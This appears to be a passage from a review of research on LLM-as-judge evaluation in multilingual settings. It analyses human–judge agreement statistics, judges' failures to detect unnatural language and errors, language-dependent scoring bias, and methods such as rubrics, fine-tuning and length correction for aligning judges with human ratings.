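Bhat and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.27 between the human and automated rankings and call this weak to moderate agreement. With so few models, chance could easily produce a figure that high. If two rankings of n models are unrelated and have no ties, the standard deviation of tau is

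√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

For unrelated rankings of 14 models, tau has a standard deviation of √(66/1,638), or about 0.20. A tau of 0.27 is about 1.35 standard deviations above zero, and unrelated rankings would produce a value at least that far from zero nearly one time in five. This assumes the researchers calculated tau over the 14 models that people rated.

The result also doesn't show that the judges' ranking was unrelated to the human one, because fourteen models are too few to distinguish no agreement from fairly good agreement.

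Much of the weak agreement between people and judges comes from GPT-5. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and a tau of 0.27 means that people and judges agreed on the order of about 58 pairs and disagreed on 33. If the judges ranked GPT-5 first and people ranked it last, they disagreed on all 13 pairs that include it. Without those pairs, 58 of the remaining 78 match, and tau rises to (58 − 20)/78, or 0.49, which is 2.3 standard deviations above zero for 13 models. The judges therefore seem to have agreed moderately well with people about the other models.

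### Agreement in Pariksha and the health care pilot

Watts and colleagues found better agreement in *Pariksha*, where the average tau was more than twice as high in both formats. The study covered 30 models in ten languages, and three people judged each item. In most languages, agreement was better for comparisons than for standalone ratings. In Bengali, for example, tau was 0.66 for comparisons and 0.43 for standalone ratings, but in Telugu it was 0.70 and 0.91.

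*Pariksha* included models such as Llama 2 7B, which came near the bottom in every language, as well as GPT-4o, which usually came near the top. Any judge that can tell terrible answers from good ones will correctly rank many pairs of answers from such different models. *Samiksha* had removed the models with obviously bad output, so more of its pairs were hard to rank. The two studies therefore don't show that automated judges became worse.

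*Pariksha* also found a milder version of the GPT-5 result. GPT-4 as a judge rated its own answers very highly, while people placed them around the middle in standalone ratings. Watts and colleagues saw this as evidence of self-preference, but that does not explain the GPT-5 result.

GPT-4 agreed with people less on culturally specific questions, which require local knowledge, than on health and finance questions. The kappa between them fell from 0.55 to 0.44 for comparisons and from 0.37 to 0.24 for standalone ratings. People also agreed with each other less on the cultural questions, but the drop was smaller, from 0.57 to 0.50 for comparisons and from 0.49 to 0.47 for standalone ratings.

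*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a health care pilot that the same three organisations ran before the main *Samiksha* study. Native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam rated three models' answers to 810 questions, and GPT-4o and Sarvam-M judged the same answers. The automated judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks. Relative to the average score, people's ratings varied about four times as much as the judges' did. Human and automated scores correlated at only about 0.13, although both put the three models in broadly the same order on standalone ratings.

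#### Do judges share a blind spot?

When several judges agree with each other, they may all be recognising good answers, or they may all be missing the same faults. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, used data from *Pariksha* and the health care pilot to investigate this. For *Pariksha*, they took 1,182 answers that three people had each rated and had five judges score them. The table shows the average correlation between two people, between two judges, and between a judge and a person:

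| What they rated | Two people | Two judges | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented facts | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On task quality, a judge agreed with a person nearly as well as another person did. On language, two judges agreed with each other as much as two people did, but a judge and a person agreed much less. The judges were therefore fairly consistent about language, but they were responding to something different from what people cared about. This is a good reason not to treat the agreement among *Samiksha*'s four judges, which picked the same winner in 92% of comparisons, as proof that they were right about GPT-5.

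Averaging more automated judges improves their agreement with people, but only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues measured agreement as an angle between sets of scores, which converts to a correlation. For language, a single judge's correlation with the average of two people was about 0.25. The average of five judges reached 0.38, compared with 0.43 for a third person. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40. They emphasise that the judges never match the human level, but the remaining gap is small compared with the improvement from using five judges instead of one.

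In the pilot's pairwise comparisons, kappa was 0.445 between judges but only 0.128 between judges and people, so switching to comparisons does not reliably make judges agree with people. Part of the gap may come from disagreement among the human raters, since no judge could closely match raters who disagreed with each other. Mukherjee and colleagues could not check this because the pilot combined 15 raters' scores without recording who gave each one.

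### Did examples of human ratings fix the judges?

Bhat and colleagues tried to correct two of the judges, Sarvam-M and Qwen3-235B, with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Each example was an answer in the same language and subject area as the one to be judged, along with its human rating. They used only answers to which both human raters had given identical scores.

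Sarvam-M's tau with the human ranking rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in Sarvam-M's ranking. Qwen3-235B already agreed better with people, and its tau rose only slightly.

The report gives p-values for Sarvam-M's agreement with people before and after the change, but not the tau values. The p-values were above 0.19 before and 0.0138 after, which match a rise in tau from 0.27 to 0.49 over 14 models. At those values, the number of model pairs that Sarvam-M and people ranked in the same order rose from 58 to 68. People had ranked GPT-5 last, so each of the five models that overtook it would have added one such pair. About half of the improvement therefore seems to come from Sarvam-M ranking GPT-5 lower.

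Bhat and colleagues do not say whether they kept the examples out of the test. If a prompt included the human rating of the answer being judged, the judge could have copied it. Copying could have affected only a small share of the 30,510 ratings if the researchers used the same examples every time, but more if they chose new ones for each answer.

If the examples included several poorly rated answers by GPT-5, Sarvam-M might have learned to recognise GPT-5's style and give it low ratings without getting better at finding faults in general. This could happen even if the exact answers were removed from the test. The researchers could check for it by taking all the examples from some models and testing the judge on answers from others.

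In the follow-up by Mukherjee and colleagues, human examples and further training helped only modestly. Across three judges, few-shot prompting raised the average correlation with human scores on the health care pilot from 0.08 to 0.12, and training on human ratings of other questions raised it to 0.13. The highest correlation was 0.18, for a version of Sarvam-M that combined training with examples in the prompt. These figures measure agreement on individual answers, so the judges' rankings of models could have improved more. But they suggest that a judge that ranks models better may still be unreliable on any particular answer.

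### Were people or the judges right about GPT-5?

Nobody systematically checked whether the 14 models' answers were correct, so it is unknown how accurate GPT-5 was compared with the others. The study therefore cannot show that the GPT-5 result came from people preferring pleasant writing to correct information.

After the pilot, the question about accuracy was replaced by one about trust, which was the closest substitute. People trusted GPT-5 least, while the automated judges gave it their highest trust score. But a person might distrust a correct answer because it is badly written or because its legal advice sounds wrong for India.

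Hamna and colleagues explain that the pilot had no reference answers because experts would have needed a great deal of time to write them and many of the questions had no single right answer. One person, for example, asked how to cook for a household where everyone liked different food and the older members had special needs. Other questions were easier to check, such as whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever. Reference answers for a sample of these would have given some indication of which models were accurate.

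The study involved experts, but their review does not settle the disagreement. Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, written a month before the launch, says that experts reviewed a representative sample of the community's ratings and that these ratings agreed with expert judgment. The full report describes a more limited exercise, in which eleven experts from six organisations rated a small selection of answers in online workshops, mostly in English, and then discussed what a good answer should contain. It does not give a figure for how often they agreed with the community raters.

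Even if GPT-5's answers were accurate, people could have had good reasons to mark them down. The Collective Intelligence Project describes a woman who writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want him to go to jail and asks how she can stay safe. A chatbot replies in English, citing the domestic violence law and telling her to complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate. The organisation considers this technically correct but prefers a reply that uses her mix of languages, gives her a confidential helpline number, and explains that a protection order is different from sending her husband to jail. Someone who prefers the second reply is choosing more useful information as well as more natural language.

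The *Samiksha* ratings do not separate these reasons well enough to show how much language fluency contributed to GPT-5's last place. Researchers could find out by having native speakers correct the language in a sample of GPT-5's answers without changing the advice, then asking new raters to score both versions. Experts would also need to check the advice, because better language could raise the scores of wrong answers.

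## Why do automated judges miss unnatural language?

The judges in *Samiksha* found almost nothing wrong with GPT-5's language, even though they were instructed to check it. A model that writes a language well can still miss problems in a text, because choosing good wording and recognising bad wording are different tasks. Current models catch most simple grammatical errors but are much less reliable on subtle errors and on correct phrasing that sounds foreign. Their scores also vary with the language of the text.

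### Writing a language and finding errors in it

When a model writes, it usually picks one of the likelier next tokens. Suppose that in its training text, people use the correct form of a verb 70% of the time and a common wrong form 30% of the time. A model that always picks the likelier form will never make the mistake. But when the same model judges someone else's sentence, the wrong form hardly stands out, because it lowers the sentence's log probability by only ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, compared with the correct form. A rare surname with a probability of 1 in 10,000 lowers it by 9.2 compared with a word the model was sure of, even though the surname is not an error. To catch the mistake, the model has to know that the form breaks a rule and report this when asked.

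*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how well 53 models find errors in 30 languages. Three linguists per language wrote sentences meant to fool language models, some with a clear grammatical error and some without. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five test models misjudged it. One Finnish example, which is not in the final test, is a sentence meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand" that uses *Thaimaaseen* instead of *Thaimaahan*. The researchers kept the hardest 50 sentences with errors and the hardest 50 without in each language, then asked every model whether each sentence had any grammar or spelling issues.

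They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of faulty sentences the model flags and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of sound sentences it passes and FP the number it wrongly flags. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the faulty sentences but also 42% of the sound ones. With 50 sentences of each kind, those rates give 39 correct flags, 11 misses, 29 correct passes and 21 false alarms, for an MCC of about 0.37. Its average MCC over the 30 languages was 0.36, level with Claude Fable 5's and higher than any other model's. The median model scored −0.02.

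The table shows the scores of four models in nine of the languages. Each language has its own sentences, so scores can be compared across a row but not down a column. With only 100 sentences per language, each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.2.

| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 (high effort) | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.15 |
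| German | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Polish | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Czech | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Finnish | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Tamil | 0.36 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Icelandic | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Khmer | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.26 | 0.42 |

A model's average across languages poorly predicts how it will do in a particular language. Grok 4.20 did no better than chance in English but beat both leading models in Japanese and Khmer. Reasoning before answering does not reliably help. It raised GPT-5.5's average from −0.07 to 0.18 but lowered Grok 4.20's from 0.20 to −0.03.

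These low scores come from sentences that the researchers chose for their difficulty. When Burkert and colleagues gave five of the models 541 other sentences by the same linguists, the MCC ranged from 0.68 for GPT-5.4 to 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers describe the errors in this second set as ordinary, but they kept only sentences that at most one of the five test models misjudged. The set therefore leaves out hard errors, much as the main test leaves out easy ones. Performance on real text is probably between the two, depending on how many of its errors are subtle.

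The researchers also had each model translate English sentences into another language and back, and checked whether the meaning survived. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 0.82 out of 1, though it scored 0.18 on error detection. They present the difference as a gap between fluency and real command of a language. But the translation task measures only whether meaning is preserved, so it is weak evidence of how natural a model's own writing is.

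### Correct sentences that still sound wrong

*M-GATE* had to leave out matters of style, but much unnatural language is grammatical. *Translationese*, for example, is wording that breaks no rule but reads as if translated from another language. A judge could do very well on grammar and still miss such wording.

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from matching instructions. Three native Estonian speakers rated 100 of the Estonian conversations. They judged about 84% coherent but found the language unnatural. It was too formal, some expressions seemed to come from English, and some of it resembled the writing of an upper-intermediate learner. Naturalness is partly a matter of taste, and the three speakers' agreement on fluency was only fair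 (kappa = 0.32).

GPT-5-mini then judged conversations in all three languages. It ranked the six models in much the same order for grammar, readability and fluency in each language, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.7 or higher. This does not show that it detected what bothered the Estonians, because a judge can consistently separate good models from bad ones while missing that even the best ones sound foreign. The judge also gave all six models lower fluency scores in Estonian than in Finnish or Hungarian. Nobody rated the Finnish and Hungarian conversations, so it is unclear whether the models wrote worse Estonian or the judge scored it more strictly.

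Chung and Freienthal emphasize coherence most. They report that the judge's coherence rankings had almost no relation between languages, with a tau of −0.06 for Estonian and Hungarian. This is hard to reconcile with their published average scores, which put the six models in nearly the same order in all three languages and so imply a tau of 0.8 or more. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that judges assess coherence less reliably outside English.

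#### Signs of translation that readers may not notice

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured translationese with a fairly simple statistical classifier. It uses features such as function words, punctuation and sequences of parts of speech, and ignores meaning. After training on speeches from the European Parliament, it could tell original German and Spanish from human translations more than 99% of the time. The researchers then applied it to passages by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B and found signs of translation in every language tested, but more in German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto than in English. Since even the English passages showed these signs, the classifier was probably detecting, in part, the general style of language models.

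Native German and Spanish speakers among the paper's authors labelled 60 sentences in each language as translated or not. Their labels disagreed with the classifier's. One likely reason is that the classifier had learned from passages of about 2,000 tokens, while the annotators saw single sentences. A slight overuse of pronouns can become detectable over several pages even if no single sentence sounds odd. An automated judge could therefore correctly detect traces of translation in a text but misjudge whether readers would mind them.

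#### Errors that native speakers marked

*JuICE* (2026) compares automated judges with native speakers on longer answers. Three models wrote stories, creative ideas and practical advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in the local languages. Native speakers and two other models marked passages that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and an error counted only if everyone who checked it agreed. In one story, the smell of jasmine made an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies.

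Ten models then tried to find the errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it marked contained a real error. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.51 out of 1. No model found more than 48% of the errors that native speakers had marked themselves.

People overlooked many errors too. The final collection has about seven errors per answer, but native speakers marked an average of only 2.26. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 found many of the others, which people accepted as errors once they saw them. People and models also tended to find different kinds of errors. About 47% of the errors that people marked required a feel for tone, connotation or local context, compared with 39% of those found by Gemini 3 Pro and 24% of those found by GPT-5.1.

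The Bengali answers show that a model can miss many language errors even when it has nothing else to look for. Before anyone marked the answers, the researchers had another model remove grammatical errors from them. About 60% of the errors that native speakers marked were still language mistakes. The model must have overlooked them or introduced some of its own while editing.

### The same content in different languages

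If a judge's scores depend on which language a text is in as well as on its quality, a 4 in Hindi may not indicate the same quality as a 4 in French. Several studies have tested this by translating answers and comparing the verdicts.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) translated the 419 pairs of answers in LLMBar, the instruction-following test, into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Translation should not change which answer is better, but four judges changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of their verdicts compared with the English version. Most of the changes made the verdicts worse. The published figures for GPT-4.1 Mini imply that about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and 4% from wrong to right. A language model did the translation and may have altered some answers, but leaving out 19 suspicious items barely changed the results.

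Yin also had the judges compare the better English answer with its own Chinese translation. They declared a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and when they picked a winner, it was more often the Chinese version. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) paired a right answer with a wrong one. When the question was in English, most of its seven judges, by contrast, leaned towards the English answer. When the question was in another language, some judges still preferred English and others preferred the language of the question. Language affects the judges' choices, but which language they favour depends on the judge and the task.

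#### Higher scores in less common languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had automated judges score professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Among reward models, languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. When comparing Hindi and French scores, a half-point bonus for Hindi could hide a fair amount of clumsy Hindi.

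Testing a judge on pairs of answers in the same language does not reveal this problem, because a judge that raises both scores by the same amount still picks the same winner. One reward model picked the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But with a single cut-off for acceptable answers, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. It gave one bad answer about free speech a score of −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. Developers could set a different cut-off for each language, but they would have to identify the language correctly. When researchers mixed English and Hindi, a standard language-identification tool labelled 44% of the texts as English, and the share of answers accepted rose from 50% to 75%.

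The earlier *MM-Eval* (2024) suggests that judges' scores instead move towards the middle as languages become less common, because poor answers get too much credit and good ones too little. The two findings could both be true if judges overrate bad answers by more than they underrate good ones, which would raise the average score.

#### Does low perplexity explain the language bias?

If judges favour text they find easy to predict, they might favour English because they have seen so much of it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this by comparing the judge's perplexity on each answer with its preference. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for several languages, the correlation was only −0.3 to −0.4 when it compared English and Chinese answers, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation). At the same difference in perplexity, the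 judge was more inclined to choose an English answer if the other one was in Chinese.

Perplexity is also a rough measure for comparing languages, because the number of tokens per character varies widely between languages and between models. Burkert and colleagues found that Khmer needs 13 times as many tokens per character as English in Mistral's models but 2.2 times as many in Google's.

For standalone scores, however, Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that judges tended to give higher scores to texts they were less certain about. Scores still differed by language after the researchers controlled for uncertainty. A preference for predictable text cannot explain why unfamiliar languages receive higher scores.

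Within a single language, a preference for predictable text should favour natural wording, but translationese may be an exception. A model that translates an English idiom literally does so because it assigned those words a high probability, and a similar model acting as judge may do the same and not mark them down. None of these studies tested this directly.

### Training a fluent model with a judge that is not

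A model trained with a judge that misses clumsy language need not become clumsy. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian chat model using verdicts from Mistral Nemo 12B, which writes poor Norwegian. Developers often teach a model to answer questions by having it imitate good answers. Few such answers exist in Norwegian, so developers usually machine-translate English ones, and the model picks up translationese along with the content.

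The researchers never trained their model on translated answers. They started with NorMistral 11B, which had already learned natural Norwegian, and taught it the format of a conversation with 1,000 English examples. The model then wrote eight answers of its own to each Norwegian prompt. The judge scored these for qualities such as correctness and safety, with an English reference answer to check against and no criterion for fluency. The training compared each score with the others in its group:

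advantage = (score − average of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

If the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, an answer that scores 8 has an advantage of 1, and an answer that scores 4 has an advantage of −1. Training makes the model more likely to write the 8-point answer and less likely to write the 4-point one. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original version. All eight answers come from a model that already writes natural Norwegian, so selecting among them for content does little harm to the language.

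Five native speakers compared the fluency of the models' answers to 100 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the new model won 67.5% of comparisons against a version trained on translated answers and 91.8% against its own judge. The researchers then repeated the training with eight different judges. On an automatic fluency scale from 0 to 100, the judges scored between 39 and 84, but every model trained with them scored between 92 and 94.

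This method protects fluency that a model already has. If the judge does not detect awkward wording, developers cannot use it to train a clumsy model to write better or to find out which of two models sounds more natural.

#### Cases of good agreement with native speakers

For their automatic scale, Samuel and colleagues trained a separate model to recognise fluent Norwegian. It learned from pairs of texts, one better than the other. Some paired a language learner's sentence with a corrected version. Others paired a natural Norwegian sentence with the same sentence translated into English and back, which taught the model to recognise translationese.

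When the native speakers agreed on which answer was more fluent, the model picked the same one 85.5% of the time. Individual annotators matched the consensus 83.2% of the time, so the model did about as well as a person. Most of these comparisons involved Mistral Nemo, whose Norwegian was clearly worse, so agreement might be lower when both texts are good. Even so, the result shows that a fairly small model can detect unnatural language after training on suitable examples.

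Judges also match people well when they can work entirely in English. In *M-GATE*'s translation task, three small models compared each original English sentence with a version translated into another language and back. Their average scores correlated at 0.78 with the average scores of three linguists, and the correlation was about the same for common and uncommon languages. But the models were instructed to ignore differences in wording and style, so their scores don't measure naturalness.

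### Which explanations hold up?

Few papers on automated judges study the languages where the judges probably do worst. A survey of 650 such papers found that only 33, or about 5%, dealt with multilingual or low-resource settings.

A shortage of training text matters in some languages. In *M-GATE*, meaning survived translation much better in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (the correlation with the logarithm of that share was 0.86). Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that judges were least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. But lack of text cannot explain failures in English, which makes up 41% of Common Crawl. On *M-GATE*'s difficult English sentences, GPT-5.4 scored −0.21 and the leading model reached only 0.59.

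Those English results fit better with the idea that models accept errors because people often make them. Burkert and colleagues had encouraged their linguists to use common mistakes. Models were more likely to miss an error than to flag a sound sentence. On average, they caught 44% of the faulty sentences and passed 54% of the sound ones. The researchers suggest that models have learned how people write, including their mistakes. They did not check whether models missed frequent mistakes more often than rare ones, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

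If the hypothesis is right, some of these misses matter less than they seem. The English test covers rules such as the subjunctive in "it is important that he go". Many native speakers would write "goes" themselves and not object to reading it. A judge that accepts "goes" is a poor checker of formal grammar but may still predict human preference well. But readers notice translationese as something a native speaker would not write, so how often people make mistakes themselves cannot explain why a judge misses it.

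English-centred norms are a more plausible reason why judges miss unnatural language. The Estonian annotators complained about expressions that seemed to come from English, and Valentini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models process other languages partly through English. A judge that works this way might accept a literal translation from English for the same reason another model wrote it. The evidence about judges themselves is indirect. When Chung and Freienthal translated the judge's instructions into Estonian, its scores changed by less than 0.05 points, so the English instructions were not the problem. The experiment cannot rule out an English influence inside the model.

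Some judges may overlook naturalness because nobody asked them to consider it, as in Zheng and colleagues' study and *Samiksha*'s pairwise comparisons. But a general request to consider it is often not enough. *Samiksha* included such a request in its standalone ratings, and *M-GATE* asked only about naturalness. More specific instructions seem to help. In *JuICE*, judges found more of the errors in tone, connotation and local context when the prompt defined each kind of error and gave examples.

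## How can a judge be adjusted to agree with human ratings?

Developers can rewrite a judge's instructions, train it on human ratings, or correct its scores afterwards with a statistical model. Each approach has made some judges agree more closely with people, usually by a few percentage points, but none works for every judge. The gains often shrink or disappear when the models, questions or languages change.

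These methods mainly make a judge better at predicting human preference. They help it identify correct answers only to the extent that the human raters checked the facts.

### Changing the instructions

A rubric describes what an answer must do to earn each score. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics on answers in 47 language varieties. Native speakers had scored the answers from 1 to 5, and eight models then scored them, sometimes with a full rubric and sometimes with only a label for each score. In some runs the models saw both answers to a question at once but still gave each its own score.

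The table shows averages over the eight models. Macro-F1 is the F1 score calculated separately for each of the five grades and then averaged, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the most common grade. The last column shows how often the judge's two scores implied the same winner or tie as the human scores.

| What the judge saw | Macro-F1 (out of 100) | Same winner or tie |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, score labels only | 22 | 39% |
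| One answer, full rubric | 27 | 41% |
| One answer, full rubric, three graded examples | 31 | 42% |
| Both answers, score labels only | 35 | 56% |
| Both answers, full rubric | 36 | 57% |

Seeing a second answer helped the judge much more than a rubric or examples did, probably because it could compare the two answers. Once it had both, the rubric added only about one point. The *Samiksha* pilot showed that comparison is not always enough.

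The choice of grading scale seems to matter less. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when a judge is consistently too generous. A judge that gives 5, 4 and 3 where people give 4, 3 and 2 correlates perfectly with them but has an ICC of only 0.67. The ICC between average human and average model scores was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.84 on 0–100 and 0.81 on 0–10.

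The type of task made a larger difference. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.91 for rating how similar two sentences are in meaning but 0.52 for rating open-ended answers from MT-Bench. Agreement was highest with the 0–10 scale on MT-Bench (0.57) and with the 0–100 scale on the sentence pairs (0.93), but each task had only 25 items, so these small differences between scales could easily be due to chance.

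#### Does less bias mean better agreement?

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine remedies for judges' biases. To measure style bias, Soumik used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings, bullet points and bold text and the other in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Style bias is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. With a plain prompt, the bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

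Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. In a combined method, the judge was asked to reason and to score five criteria, each comparison was run in both orders, and conflicting verdicts were recorded as a tie. Style bias under this method was 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.73 for Claude and 0.35 for Llama.

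The next table shows how often the judges matched human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, and how often they chose the right answer in 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
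| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |

The combined remedy raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points even though Claude's style bias rose slightly, so the improvement must have come from something other than reduced style bias. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, part of the gain may come from ties. People declared a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons, while Flash declared one in 4% with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined remedy. LLMBar has no ties, so every extra tie is a mistake, and the combined remedy made three of the five judges worse there.

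The five criteria in the combined remedy did little on their own. Adding these general criteria, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, to the plain prompt changed agreement on MT-Bench by between −1 and +2 points. Some remedies also had side effects. In a separate test with padded answers, GPT-4o and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version with the plain prompt but the longer one with the combined remedy.

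A judge meant to predict human preference may not need a style bias of zero. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared the formatted and plain versions in 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted one 57% of the time, a style bias of 0.14. GPT-4o's style bias was already close to that. But the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so this sample is too small to set a target.

#### Revising the prompt repeatedly

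A judge's prompt may become less suitable as the answers it rates change. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps comparing a judge's scores with human ones and periodically looks for a better prompt. In one version, a stronger model reads a batch of recent ratings and writes 12 new rubrics, six from scratch and six by editing the current one. The system tests these and the current prompt on rated answers and keeps whichever does best. Other versions add rules to the prompt or search for the most useful set of worked examples.

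The researchers tested the system on streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low human scores. In one type of stream, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, a version that rewrote the rubric had 58% less error than the original prompt just before the change. It had 12% more error than the original prompt just after the change, and 25% less two revisions later.

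The rubric may have been partly fitted to which scores were common, which would stop helping once the mix of scores changed. Kleinkop and colleagues consider such specialisation likely but do not establish the cause. In the best case, revising the prompt whenever recent errors grew too large, instead of on a fixed schedule, lowered the average error from 0.53 points to 0.47.

In these experiments, a human score arrived immediately for every item. A developer with that much human feedback would hardly need an automated judge, so the results show what is possible under ideal conditions. With only occasional ratings, the system would take longer to detect a change and have less evidence for choosing a new prompt.

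### Training a judge on native speakers' ratings

Prompts can only draw on what a judge already knows, and many judges don't know what sounds natural in a given language. Whitehouse and colleagues collected their ratings partly to find out whether training could teach them. The ratings cover four qualities:

- **Fluency:** whether the language is clear, coherent and free of errors, compared with that of an expert native speaker.
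- **Tone:** whether the answer is helpful, engaging and fair.
- **Localised tone:** whether its expressions and manners suit the place. One question asks how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering.
- **Localised factuality:** whether it is true and complete for that place, for example about how people prepare for a local holiday.

Native speakers from each region translated and adapted the questions, and models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick answered them. At least three people scored each answer. This produced 6,423 pairs of answers with 81,014 ratings.

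Agreement between raters was high, probably partly because of detailed rubrics and screening tests that removed unreliable raters. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle many raters and missing scores, was 0.84 overall and 0.82 for fluency. The Estonian speakers in Chung and Freienthal's study agreed much less on fluency, although the two studies' statistics are not strictly comparable.

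The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 Scout, to judge pairs of answers. In supervised training, each model learned to predict the human scores directly. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote out their reasoning before giving scores, and were rewarded for how well the scores matched the human ones. For each of the two answers, a model got 1 point for the exact human score or 0.5 for a score one away. It got another point for putting the two answers in the right order, and lost points for output in the wrong format.

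Suppose people scored two answers 4 and 2. A judge that gives 4 and 3 earns 2.5 points: 1 for matching the first score, 0.5 for being one off on the second, and 1 for ranking the answers in the right order. A judge that gives 3 and 3 earns 0.5 for each score but nothing for order, because it rates the answers equally, so its total is 1. Without the point for order, the two judges would differ by only half a point.

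Reinforcement learning raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy at identifying the winner or a tie from 56.3% to 62.6% on pairs not used in training, while supervised training raised it to 60.1%. Qwen3-4B rose from 57.1% to 60.0% with reinforcement learning but fell to 53.7% with supervised training, which had taught it to answer without reasoning. GPT-4.1, the best judge without such training, scored 59.2%. Whitehouse and colleagues describe their best judge as comparable to human annotators, though it was wrong on 37% of pairs.

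For Qwen3-4B, training raised macro-F1 by up to 5.7 points on fluency and localised tone, which both started at about 32. The score for localised factuality started at 22.5 and rose by at most 0.6. A judge can learn what people find natural from their ratings, but it cannot learn the local facts it lacks from a few thousand of them. The researchers suggest giving the judge a search tool for questions of local factuality.

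### Removing the effect of length

A statistical correction adjusts a judge's verdicts without changing the judge itself. The best-known example is for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. AlpacaEval originally had no correction for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once it became a public leaderboard, wordy models could gain much more from the judge's preference than from that of human raters.

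Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The method resembles style control, but it works on an automated judge's verdicts instead of human votes. It fits this regression:

logit P(judge prefers the model) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(L) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × d

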